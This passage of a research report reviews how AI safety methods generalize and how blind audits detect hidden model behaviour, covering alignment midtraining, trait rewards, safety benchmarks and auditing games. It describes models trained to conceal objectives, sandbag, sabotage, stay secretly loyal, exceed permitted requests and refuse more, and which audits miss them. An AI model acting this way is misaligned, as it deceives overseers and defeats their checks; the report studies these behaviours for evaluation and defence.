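That suggests that the tests were the cause, though not conclusively. The differences on the original questions were smaller than in the original study, and a small effect is easy to miss in a noisier test. OpenAI also trained only one model of each kind, so some differences may be due to chance.

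Even if the tests were the cause, the problem could have been their format or their unfamiliar situations. Like the questions, the documents describe an AI choosing between two actions, but an agent has to act over many steps. OpenAI could separate these explanations by writing documents about a random half of its agent scenarios and testing on both halves. The problem would be unfamiliarity if the documents helped only with the half they described, and more likely the format if they helped with neither.

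### How later training can undo the documents' effect

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), an outside group, have since studied the effect of later training more directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies give the same answer.

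When the policies later disagreed, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. The two models described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed this difference in behaviour.

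In another model, the charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points when later fine-tuning used worked examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. This supports the idea that reasoning training, which also relies on reinforcement learning, erased some of the effect in OpenAI's experiment. But the ship setting is very simple, and Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition.

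Training on documents may work better when later training reinforces it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about the specification they were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them for alignment. This substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents. OpenAI's re-test did not include the later fine-tuning, so it is only weak evidence against combining documents with safety training.

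### Evaluations built from users' conversations

One of the chat evaluations in the re-test used real conversations with ChatGPT, which are less likely than invented scenarios to look staged. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI builds such tests. OpenAI takes conversations from users who let their data be used to improve models, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model grades it.

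OpenAI picked the conversations for the re-test because they reliably led to deception, so the scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how common deception is. A random sample of conversations would give an estimate of how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use.

Random samples also seem better for predicting change. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time using random samples, compared with 54% using conversations chosen for their difficulty. Their predictions of exact rates were less reliable. In the worst case, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it did so in 35.2.

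These tests also reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional evaluation as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The share of regenerated replies it classified as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations.

A test built this way is still closer to a known held-out set than to an unannounced task, because OpenAI's developers know what conversations with ChatGPT are like and can train on similar ones. That matters less than usual if the goal is to predict how the model will behave in such conversations. But the test can't include situations that users haven't yet created, and like any random sample, it will usually miss very rare failures.

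Outsiders can't access OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates of misbehaviour rates based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. WildChat is a reasonable substitute for OpenAI's data on ordinary chat, though Williams and colleagues did not test it for agents.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

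OpenAI's method, published in June 2026, rewards a model for how it behaves instead of having it read about other AIs. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. They had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve fields, from health to law, with criteria for grading the replies. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes. This would require installing new firmware while most of the robots are working, so the model should look for a safer way.

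These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing power, on only ordinary data. They also trained a version in which the 5% consisted only of conversations about health.

| Training and tests | Evaluations improved | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, all independently built evaluations | 44 of 53 | 9.1 points |
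| All fields, only evaluations from real conversations | 14 of 16 | 3.6 points |
| Health only, evaluations outside health | 17 of 19 | 11.3 points |

The model's scores improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 of the 53 evaluations and got significantly worse on 3. The first two rows imply that scores on the 37 evaluations not based on real conversations improved by an average of 11.5 points, about three times as much as on the others. Real conversations may have left less room for improvement, but users will probably still benefit less than the headline figure suggests.

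The reward seems to have caused the improvement. With the original reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, it didn't improve significantly on any of them.

Part of the improvement comes from refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where neither model refused, and still found gains on 19 of 20 evaluations, averaging 11 points. But seven of those 20 measured traits they had trained, and the average gain on the other 13 was 6 points.

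When refusals were excluded, the gain nearly vanished on two of the most relevant evaluations, with a change of -0.3 points for deception revealed in the model's reasoning and +0.2 for scheming. The model was therefore hardly more honest when it did the task, though the gains on those tests may still have value because refusing can be the right response to a request that invites deception. The test for cheating on impossible coding problems is a better example of changed behaviour, because the score improved from 14.5% to 36.4% among cases without refusals.

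### Checks under adversarial pressure

The researchers also tried to push the model into behaving badly by telling it to play a doctor who gives poor advice. Its average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's fell much further, from 0.395 to 0.144. Both models improved by about the same amount when told to be a careful medical adviser, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore such instructions.

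This check is useful but much weaker than an adaptive attack, because the researchers used a few fixed prompts and did not search for ones that would defeat this model. The prompts were also about health and mental health, which the training data covered.

In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas too. Across three broader alignment evaluations, scores fell by an average of 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale for the model trained for beneficial traits, compared with 0.36 for a model without that training. The researchers acknowledge that reinforcement learning of any kind might have provided some of the protection, because the second model had not been through any.

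### The evaluations came before the method

Jagadeesh and colleagues call the 53 evaluations independently constructed, which is true in that nobody built them for the new training data. But the researchers already knew many of them. Before creating the data, they examined how 13 OpenAI models scored on 33 alignment evaluations. The weak correlations they found between scores led them to look for broad traits that might improve many scores at once. They don't mention freezing the method before seeing the results.

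In a blog post about the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the spread of good behaviour from health to other areas initially surprised them and partly inspired the project. So they had apparently also seen signs of their most striking result before they ran the health-only experiment, which makes the experiment a controlled check of something they had reason to expect.

Under this report's definitions, these evaluations were out-of-distribution but not unannounced. Choosing the best of several variants is unlikely to explain the main result. If each evaluation were an independent coin toss, the chance of at least 44 improvements out of 53 would be less than one in a million. The evaluations are correlated, so the real odds are less extreme, but it would still take a great deal of selection to produce this result.

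A more serious concern is that the training may have been designed with the tests in mind. A team that knows its model will be tested for deception has good reason to reward truthfulness. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the training and the tests may depend on the same underlying tendencies, and consider this part of their hypothesis. If honesty in medical advice and honesty in coding come from one tendency, training it in one subject should improve honesty in others. The health-only results support this, but they show transfer to new subjects more clearly than transfer to kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers hadn't thought of.

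### Why one method carried over and the other did not

The two methods differ in several ways that could explain their results. Training on the documents came before a long stage of reasoning training, which could have weakened their effect. The rewards for beneficial traits continued throughout reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested the model immediately afterwards. The comparison would be fairer if that model also went through a further stage of ordinary reasoning training before testing.

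Practising a behaviour may also generalize better than reading about it. Baines and colleagues found some evidence for this when they left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning examples. In their largest model, the charter documents raised compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed the rules in action.

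Finally, OpenAI's researchers could adjust their own method until it worked, whereas the published documents were tried only once, in an unfamiliar training process. The trait data may also have benefited from the earlier study. One of that study's chat benchmarks was much like the later training data, covering twelve fields and grading replies for traits such as respect for human agency, and Jagadeesh worked on both projects. The experiments don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

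### What an outside re-test adds

When another group re-tests a method, the developers can't tune it to the new tests. The group can also add comparisons that the developers left out, such as the unrelated text that Baines and colleagues used as a control. But a poor result may mean that the group applied the method badly.

OpenAI reduced this risk by first repeating the original questions. If the documents had made no difference on those questions, the failures elsewhere would have shown little about how well the method generalizes. Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote the original study, also commented on the work. Ideally, a method's developers would approve the whole training procedure before anyone runs the new tests, so that neither side could blame the procedure afterwards.

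The same approach would work for beneficial traits. Another company could train its own model on the published list of traits, check that the trait scores rise, and then run evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues had never used. If most of those improved too, the developers' knowledge of the original 53 evaluations would no longer plausibly explain the gains.

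## Benchmarks that train safety on some tasks and test it on others

Researchers can also test whether safety carries over by training a model on some of a benchmark's tasks and testing it on the rest. The tasks share a format and a scoring rule, so a drop in score is easier to interpret than in OpenAI's re-test, where the model, the training and the tests all changed at once. But the benchmark's builders know every task in it, so the test tasks are new only to the model.

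### GENIES and the judgment of reward models

An early benchmark of this kind tested *reward models*, which stand in for human judges when developers train a language model. A typical reward model reads an instruction and two answers and predicts which answer follows the instruction better. Developers train it on answers that people can compare reliably, but also want to use it on work that people can't judge well, such as advanced research, where they have to hope its predictions generalize.

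Nobody can check this directly, so Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 substitute tests in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. In each test, a reward model trains on one dataset, such as easy programming problems, and then judges answers from another, such as hard ones. In some tests, the two datasets are simply very different. For example, a model trained to judge Python programs picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

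Other shifts test for particular mistakes, and the results were much worse. After training on ordinary instructions, the reward model preferred a disobedient answer if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. It also preferred correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the model favored answers that sounded like a typical person on the internet and had not learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions.

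The final benchmark contains 15 of the 69 shifts, chosen because they were varied and standard fine-tuning handled them badly. The best of the seven methods tested was *mass mean shift*, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good answers from bad. Even this method scored close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts.

An ordinary held-out test would have favored a different method. When training and test examples came from the same dataset, standard fine-tuning averaged 94% and mass mean shift 86%. To compare them on the 15 shifts, Clymer and colleagues used

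gain = (S − Z) / T,

where S is the accuracy after training on the first dataset, Z the accuracy without training, and T the accuracy the model can reach by training on the second dataset. By this measure, mass mean shift gained 12% and standard fine-tuning only 4%, out of a possible 48%.

That comparison is unfair to standard fine-tuning, because the researchers had picked the 15 shifts partly for its failures. Choosing the tests on which a method scored lowest makes it look worse than it is, which is the selection effect in reverse. Across the wider sets of shifts, the two methods tied at 7% on large shifts, and mass mean shift led 14% to 9% on probing shifts. Because of this selection, 6 failures out of 15 is also not an estimate of how often reward models fail in general.

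The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* still describes the generalization of existing reward models as very limited. In one experiment it cites, replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different base models favor different values, even when trained on the same data. This fits Clymer and colleagues' finding that a reward model's preferences come partly from the text its base model learned from.

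A recent training method brought only small gains outside the three subjects it covered. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that training raised accuracy on chat answers from 59.4% to 61.0%, and that on one creative-writing test the method did worse than a simpler alternative (65.0% against 67.7%). Average accuracy may also be the wrong standard. Clymer and colleagues point out that a language model trained with a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the reward model has to perform well even in the worst case, much like a classifier under an adaptive attack.

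### Copying a safe teacher and an unsafe one

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety is harder than competence for agents to carry over to new tasks. The researchers had a "student" model copy a teacher on some tasks, then measured how closely it matched the teacher on others.

Each student learns from one of two kinds of teacher. The unsafe teacher does the task and ignores any risk, while the safe teacher does the same task but avoids dangerous situations or copes with trouble. Both kinds of student are then tested on the same unseen tasks. If those tasks were just harder than the training tasks, both students should do worse on them, so a much larger drop for the safe student suggests a problem with safety in particular. Most of the comparisons in earlier sections had no such control.

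Slutzky and colleagues' explanation is that the right behavior varies more from task to task when it also has to be safe. If a drone's destination moves by a metre, the direct route turns only slightly, but the safe route around an obstacle may switch from the left side to the right.

The *Lipschitz constant* measures this sensitivity. It is the most that the right behavior can change per unit of change in the task:

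L = max over tasks a and b of ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖,

where f(a) is the right behavior on task a and ‖·‖ measures size. Suppose a student has learned exactly what to do on its training tasks, and the nearest one is 0.1 away from a new task. With a constant of 1, the right behavior on the new task differs from what the student knows by at most 0.1. With a constant of 5, it can differ by 0.5.

Getting back to 0.1 would require training tasks that are five times as close together. If tasks vary in two ways, that takes about 25 times as many tasks, and if they vary in ten ways, almost 10 million times as many. This is why Slutzky and colleagues doubt that more training on a limited set of tasks will be enough.

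The argument has two weaknesses. The constant is a maximum, so a high value may come from a few hard tasks while the rest are easy. It also depends on scale, because doubling the size of every action doubles the constant without making the behavior harder to learn. The experiments avoid the scale problem by measuring errors relative to the size of the correct action.

### A theorem for simple control systems

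Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of their claim for *linear-quadratic control*, a standard problem in engineering. A system has a state x, such as the position and speed of a machine. At each step, the controller chooses an action u, and a disturbance w may push the system off course:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + D·w(t).

The matrices A, B and D describe how much of the old state carries over, what the actions do, and where disturbances act. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, which penalizes deviations and effort. The matrix Q is the task, because it sets which deviations matter most. For each Q, the unsafe controller K_unsafe(Q) earns the best average reward, and the safe controller K_safe(Q) earns the best reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. The theorem is

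L(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] · L(K_unsafe).

Here, ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a state. The number α, between 0 and 1, is high if the system is most persistent and most responsive in the same direction in which acting is cheapest. The theorem requires three conditions:

- The system must settle quickly by itself. Rearranged, the condition is ‖A‖ < 1 / [1 + √2(1 + ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)], so less than about 41% of a deviation can remain after each step, even in the most lenient case.
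- A, B and D must be symmetric, and the order in which one multiplies them with each other or with R must not matter. The problem then splits into separate one-dimensional ones.
- In at least one of the directions that determine α, neither A nor D can be zero.

The factor in front of L(K_unsafe) can be arbitrarily large, but when it is less than 1, the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is more sensitive. With the values from one of the researchers' simulations (‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9), the factor is 0.243/‖A‖, which is 2.4 for ‖A‖ = 0.1 but only 0.8 for ‖A‖ = 0.3. The guarantee is therefore weaker for the systems people worry about than for those that hardly need a controller.

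The estimated constant was still consistently higher for the safe controller in simulations of random systems that broke the theorem's conditions, with ‖A‖ as high as 0.7. The theorem shows that the effect can exist, but the claim that it is common depends on experiments.

### Errors on seen and unseen tasks

The researchers trained students in three settings. In the control problem, they drew 1,000 tasks at random and trained on 80% of them. In another setting, a small simulated quadcopter had to fly to one of 40 positions, 30 of which were used for training. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another handled a force of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight.

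The third setting is the closest to a commercial agent. Llama 3.2, a small language model with about a billion weights, learned from GPT-5.2 how to create and update customer records in a web browser. The safe teacher also followed seven rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning them before entering a phone number with too few digits. The researchers trained the model on 24 of the 30 tasks, chosen at random, and tested it on the other six.

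For control and the quadcopter, the table shows the typical error as a percentage of the size of the teacher's action, calculated from the published squared errors. For customer records, it shows the percentage of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Safe | 1.5% | 63% |
| Control | Unsafe | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids cubes) | 0.8% | 12% |
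| Quadcopter | Safe (copes with force) | 0.8% | 14% |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

In the control problem, the difference remained even with many more training tasks. In a version where the student learned the controller itself from 64,000 tasks, its typical error on unseen tasks was 36% with the safe teacher and 4% with the unsafe one.

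The errors on seen tasks come from fresh runs with new starting positions or new customer details, so they are what a known held-out set would measure. The safe and unsafe students did about equally well on these runs, so a developer who tested only on new examples of the training tasks would have missed the problem.

In the customer-records experiment, the safe student's error rose by 9.5 points on unseen tasks and the unsafe student's by 1.2. The difference of 8.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error, estimated from the variation between the eight repetitions, is roughly 2 points.

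It is less clear how much danger those 8.3 points represent, because the experiment measured mismatches with the teacher rather than broken rules. A student that gives the right warning in different words is marked wrong. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra steps, presumably mostly warnings. If the safe student made errors on all other actions as often as the unsafe student did, its 25.9% error rate would mean that it failed to reproduce about nine in ten of the extra steps. That would be alarming if it left the warnings out, but harmless if it only reworded them. Slutzky and colleagues had written automatic checks for whether an agent followed the rules, and the rate of violations on unseen tasks would settle the question.

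The students also had less information than most real agents would have. The language model never saw the seven rules and had to infer them from examples. The quadcopter's network received the positions of the quadcopter and the target but no map of the cubes, so it could not have learned in training about a cube that lay only on the way to an unseen target.

### Safety training that did carry over

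Other experiments from 2026 had better results. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than following it could. The rule in one task limited the agent's requests to an outside service, but the software let it make more. Shen trained one version on the task reward alone and another with a penalty for every run that broke a rule.

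On the request task, the original model finished the job without a violation in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the reward alone reduced this to 25.0%, and training with the penalty raised it to 91.7%. The penalized model also broke fewer rules when Shen reworded them or replaced the overall limit with separate limits for each account. When the rules allowed more requests, it made more, so it had not just learned to make as few as possible.

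Shen then tried kinds of task left out of training. In one, the owner of a project changes the validation rules after the agent's work has already passed, so the agent has to get new evidence before publishing. On 32 such tasks, the penalized model finished safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on reward alone. Even if the two attempts at each task are counted as one, the standard error of this 36-point difference is only about 10 points.

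The difference isn't all due to safety training, however. Shen found that training on reward alone increased violations in new scenarios too, so part of the 36 points may come from the comparison model getting worse, rather than from the safety-trained model improving on the original.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied whether safety survives later training for something else. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one, a user asks for a patient's dose of a diabetes drug to be increased without giving the new amount, and a safe agent finds out or asks. For each of three repetitions, Plaut divided the tasks at random into 72 for training and 72 for testing. He trained four open models first on safety and then on helpfulness, and measured

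persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness only).

The average was 0.84, meaning 84% of the benefit survived. All the scores came from unseen tasks and a grading model not used in training, so the models had not just learned one grader's preferences. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo most of the benefit. He has not ruled out that this training was ineffective in his setup.

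As the models became safer, they generally became less helpful. Across all training runs, changes in helpfulness accounted for 77% of the variation in changes in safety, and no run clearly improved both. On ToolEmu, an agent that refuses to do anything usually gets full marks for safety and none for helpfulness.

### Why the results differ

Slutzky and colleagues' argument suggests why Plaut's models generalized. An agent that always stops to ask before acting behaves the same way on every task, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and it has nothing to relearn. Caution should therefore carry over to new tasks much more easily than the skill of finishing each one safely. Plaut also did not compare seen with unseen tasks, so his results don't rule out a gap between them.

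Shen's model did learn to finish jobs safely, but its instructions stated the rules in both training and testing. It had to read a new rule and apply it, whereas Slutzky and colleagues' students had to work out from examples what the teacher would do. Checking the rules before acting may be a single habit that works across many tasks. The training methods also differed, since Shen's model learned from the consequences of its own actions and the students only copied the teacher. Repeating the experiment with the seven rules in the customer-records student's prompt would show how much of the gap comes from having to guess them.

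Protection can also carry over when only the tools change. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes a defence against harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation. Its developers set it up with 55 file-system tasks and tested it on eight other kinds of software, including databases and online shops. Attacks succeeded 41% to 63% of the time against three unprotected models, but with the defence they succeeded at most 13.3% of the time on any of the new software. The type of attack seems to have stayed the same, so this is a weaker test of generalization than a new kind of risk would be.

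Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, protect an agent with a separate system that learns from each finished task. They let the system learn from 512 episodes, froze it and tested it on 300 others, two thirds of them from four scenarios that did not appear in the first 512. The share of unsafe outcomes was 7.7%, compared with 24% to 29% for three other protected systems and 75% for the agent alone.

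So safety sometimes does carry over to new tasks. This seems to happen most easily when the safe behavior is similar across tasks or when the agent can read the rule that applies, and least easily when the agent has to infer a different safe response for each task.

### What to measure on unseen tasks

Despite their different results, Slutzky and Shen both found that competence on unseen tasks poorly predicts safety on them. In Shen's tasks with changing validation rules, the model trained on reward alone did all the actual work in every attempt, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of work quality, but it failed to finish safely in 47% of attempts. On the request task, training on reward alone increased the amount of work done under the stricter limit from 0.68 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the model made requests it had no permission to make.

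Evaluators therefore need to measure competence and safety separately, on both seen and unseen tasks. These four measurements show whether safety drops more than competence on the unseen tasks.

An agent can get a high safety score by doing nothing, so Cheng and colleagues also report the share of tasks that an agent completed both safely and successfully. An agent that refused every request would score zero on this measure. Their system scored 78%, and the unprotected agent scored 17%.

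### What the benchmarks show about surprise

A random split, like the ones Slutzky and Plaut used, makes the seen and unseen tasks comparable on average, so the gap in results between them measures the effect of training the model on a task. Because the researchers knew about both sets of tasks, these experiments can't measure the effect of developers knowing about a task.

Knowing the test tasks in advance matters most when researchers are presenting their own method. Shen designed both the training tasks and the test tasks, and could have kept adjusting the penalty or the environments until safety carried over. There is no sign that this happened, but an outsider can't tell. Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by using separate validation tasks to choose between versions of their system and then freezing it, although they still knew what the final test contained.

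Slutzky and colleagues used standard training methods and reported a failure, so tuning to the test tasks is unlikely to explain their result. But their choice of safety rules could affect the size of the gap. They replaced all of the benchmark's original rules, many of which were arbitrary, such as filling in the job title before the first name, with seven of their own. The new rules are more sensible but depend more on the details of each task, and according to the theory, this dependence makes safety hard to carry over to other tasks.

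GENIES has a different problem because anyone can now download its 15 shifts. Its rules forbid training on the target data, but a developer can try 20 methods and keep the one with the best target scores, so the targets are development tasks for new methods.

An outside organizer could add an unannounced test to any of these benchmarks by writing a new pool of tasks and dividing it at random into three parts. Developers would train on the first part, could see and test on the second, and would learn of the third only after freezing their method. The drop in performance from the training tasks to the visible test tasks would show how much the model's performance depended on having trained on the tasks. Any further drop on the hidden tasks, beyond what chance would explain, would show how much the result depended on developers knowing the test.

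Writing enough tasks need not be expensive. Shen's software generates them automatically, at an estimated cost of about two cents each, and checks that every task can be finished within the rules. New tasks would surprise developers only mildly if they already knew the generator. But in a separate trial, the software produced seven usable new kinds of workflow from 24 requests. An organizer could keep workflows like these secret until the developers had frozen their methods.

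## Blind audits of models with hidden behaviour

Secrecy can also help test whether people would notice that a model is unsafe. In a *blind audit*, or auditing game, a red team trains a hidden property into a model, and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is or, if there are several models, which of them have it. The blue team prepares most of its methods beforehand.

The blue team often knows roughly what kind of problem to look for, just as entrants in a surprise-language contest know the task. It can also adapt its methods as it learns more about the model. A blind audit therefore tests people and their tools together rather than a fixed method, as DARPA's 2003 exercise did.

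### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe a blind audit they ran at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, even when this made its answers worse for users. They taught it 52 invented reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained it to conceal its objective when questioned.

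VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data all uncovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model text and read its output, and failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks told VentureBeat that teams of people spend "a few days" on such audits.

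*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this result in its study of what auditors need. Access probably mattered, but the comparison is weak because only one team lacked it. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team without access. In the paper's own experiments, deeper access to a model's internals did not always help lie detectors identify kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on.

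The training data also gave the three successful teams unusually direct help. Marks (2025) acknowledges in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that many of the documents more or less state what is wrong with the model, so an auditor who finds one immediately understands most of the problem. If a model had picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data would probably contain no such document. The game also included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

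### Detecting deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), did include harmless models. It tested whether auditors can detect *sandbagging*, which is when a model conceals what it can do. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that deliberately did badly could be given too few.

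The red team gave the blue team five models, two that deliberately underperformed on at least one test and three that were benign. The blue team, of three or four people, had to classify each one. It could compare each model with a smaller one that it knew to be benign, but not with the other four, because a real evaluator might have only one model to examine. A referee enforced the rules and judged the answers.

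| | Trial game | Final game, phase 1 | Final game, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Five simpler ones | Five | The same five |
| Time limit | 40 person-hours | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Blue team could train the models | No | No | Yes |
| Correctly classified | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In phase 1, the blue team wrongly flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two underperforming models, which it recommended as the only one fit for use. In phase 2, it caught that model and cleared one of the benign ones, but it no longer suspected the other underperforming model. In both phases, it scored lower than the three out of five it would have got by calling every model benign.

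The blue team had done much better in the trial game, even though it had only a quarter as much time as in phase 1. It caught one of the two underperforming models, was moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the benign ones. But the red team had made little effort to fool it. If the institute had stopped after the trial, the same general approach would have looked fairly reliable.

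A later auditing game at Anthropic also used models that were relatively easy to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated auditor tested all five, and a human auditor then read some of the most suspicious transcripts. He classified every model correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur.

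The difference between five out of five in this game and one out of five in the UK game is probably due more to the models than to the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to overt sabotage.

### Why methods look better once the answer is known

After the final game, Taylor and colleagues tried several more methods, this time knowing which models were underperforming. Some looked promising, including one that adds random noise to a model's weights to see whether its scores rise. The researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in the blind game, because knowing the answers helps in less obvious ways even when no method was trained on them.

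The biggest advantage is knowing where to look. Marks writes that almost all the work in an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis, and that testing it is relatively easy. Suppose a model could have any one of 200 hidden faults, and a two-hour test for a particular fault detects it 90% of the time. A researcher who knows the fault has a 90% chance of confirming it within two hours. A blind team with 160 hours can test for only 80 of the 200 faults, so it has a 36% chance of finding the right one.

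The blind team also gets more false alarms. If each test wrongly signals a fault 5% of the time, 80 tests will produce about four false alarms, and only about one alarm in twelve will be right. The informed researcher runs only one test, with the same accuracy, and hardly has to worry about false alarms.

Researchers who know the answer can also keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer. Suppose two of five models have hidden behaviour, and a useless method ranks all five by suspicion in random order. It has a one-in-ten chance of putting those two on top. If a researcher tries 20 independent versions of the method, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets both right. That version will look like a working detector, and the researcher can sincerely explain why its settings make sense. A blind team could produce the same 20 rankings but wouldn't know which to believe. This is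 the selection effect described earlier, applied to detection methods instead of model variants.

Finally, ambiguous evidence is easier to interpret when you already know the answer. One of the methods tried after the UK game breaks a model's internal activity into features and gives each a short description. In the underperforming models, some of the most active features related to errors and hedging, which seems like evidence of underperformance. But in the unmodified version of the same model, the most active feature was about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything in these tests. Taylor and colleagues admit that a blind team might have taken this as a sign that the unmodified model was underperforming.

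In phase 1 of the game, a measure of deception based on the models' internal activity correctly pointed to the underperforming model that the blue team missed. The team had also seen this measure give false alarms and didn't trust it enough to act on it. An audit succeeds only if the auditors can tell when to trust a tool's results, so it isn't enough that the measure turned out to be right.

### Measuring what prior knowledge is worth

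In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured the effect of prior knowledge more directly. They trained models to secretly favour a particular politician in certain situations, then audited them with the same five techniques, varying how much the auditors knew. Auditors who didn't know whom a model favoured never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of situation would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in up to 17% of attempts.

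When an automated auditor was given both the politician and the trigger, the smallest trained model behaved disloyally to its users in 40% of conversations, but a model of the same size without that training produced similar responses in 70%. An auditor given a precise description of a behaviour can elicit it from a model that was never trained to show it. After-the-fact tests therefore need to include models without the hidden behaviour as well as models with it.

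Fabien Roger, Lamerton's co-author, is less worried than Marks about testing methods when researchers already know the answer. In a comment on Marks's post, he argues that a method's success rate on a given model is often close to 0% or 100%, so researchers who know the answer but try not to cheat can still see which methods help. As he understood it, the blind teams in Marks and colleagues' game produced no big surprises about which methods worked best.

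Roger's argument is convincing for methods that make the answer obvious, such as a search that turns up a training document describing the fault, but less convincing when somebody has to interpret the output. However, a method that fails even when researchers know the answer will rarely succeed when they don't. Researchers can use informed tests to discard bad methods and save the blind games for the rest.

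An auditing technique that works on one model may not work on another, even a close copy. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Marks and colleagues' model from a publicly available one. Two techniques that had exposed the original's objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples almost never worked on the copy. The researchers found an internal feature that was active when the copy exploited the invented biases, but were unsure whether it would have helped a blind team.

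### Repeating a game with automated auditors

Taylor and colleagues don't estimate how often their methods would detect underperformance in general. They had one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial, and a team can't repeat the audit on the same models once it has learned the answers. Even if the models were a random sample, two correct answers out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%.

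A language model can repeat a game because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an automated auditor solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of runs, and that pooling findings from many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the auditor, so the developers knew the hidden behaviour even though the auditor was not told.

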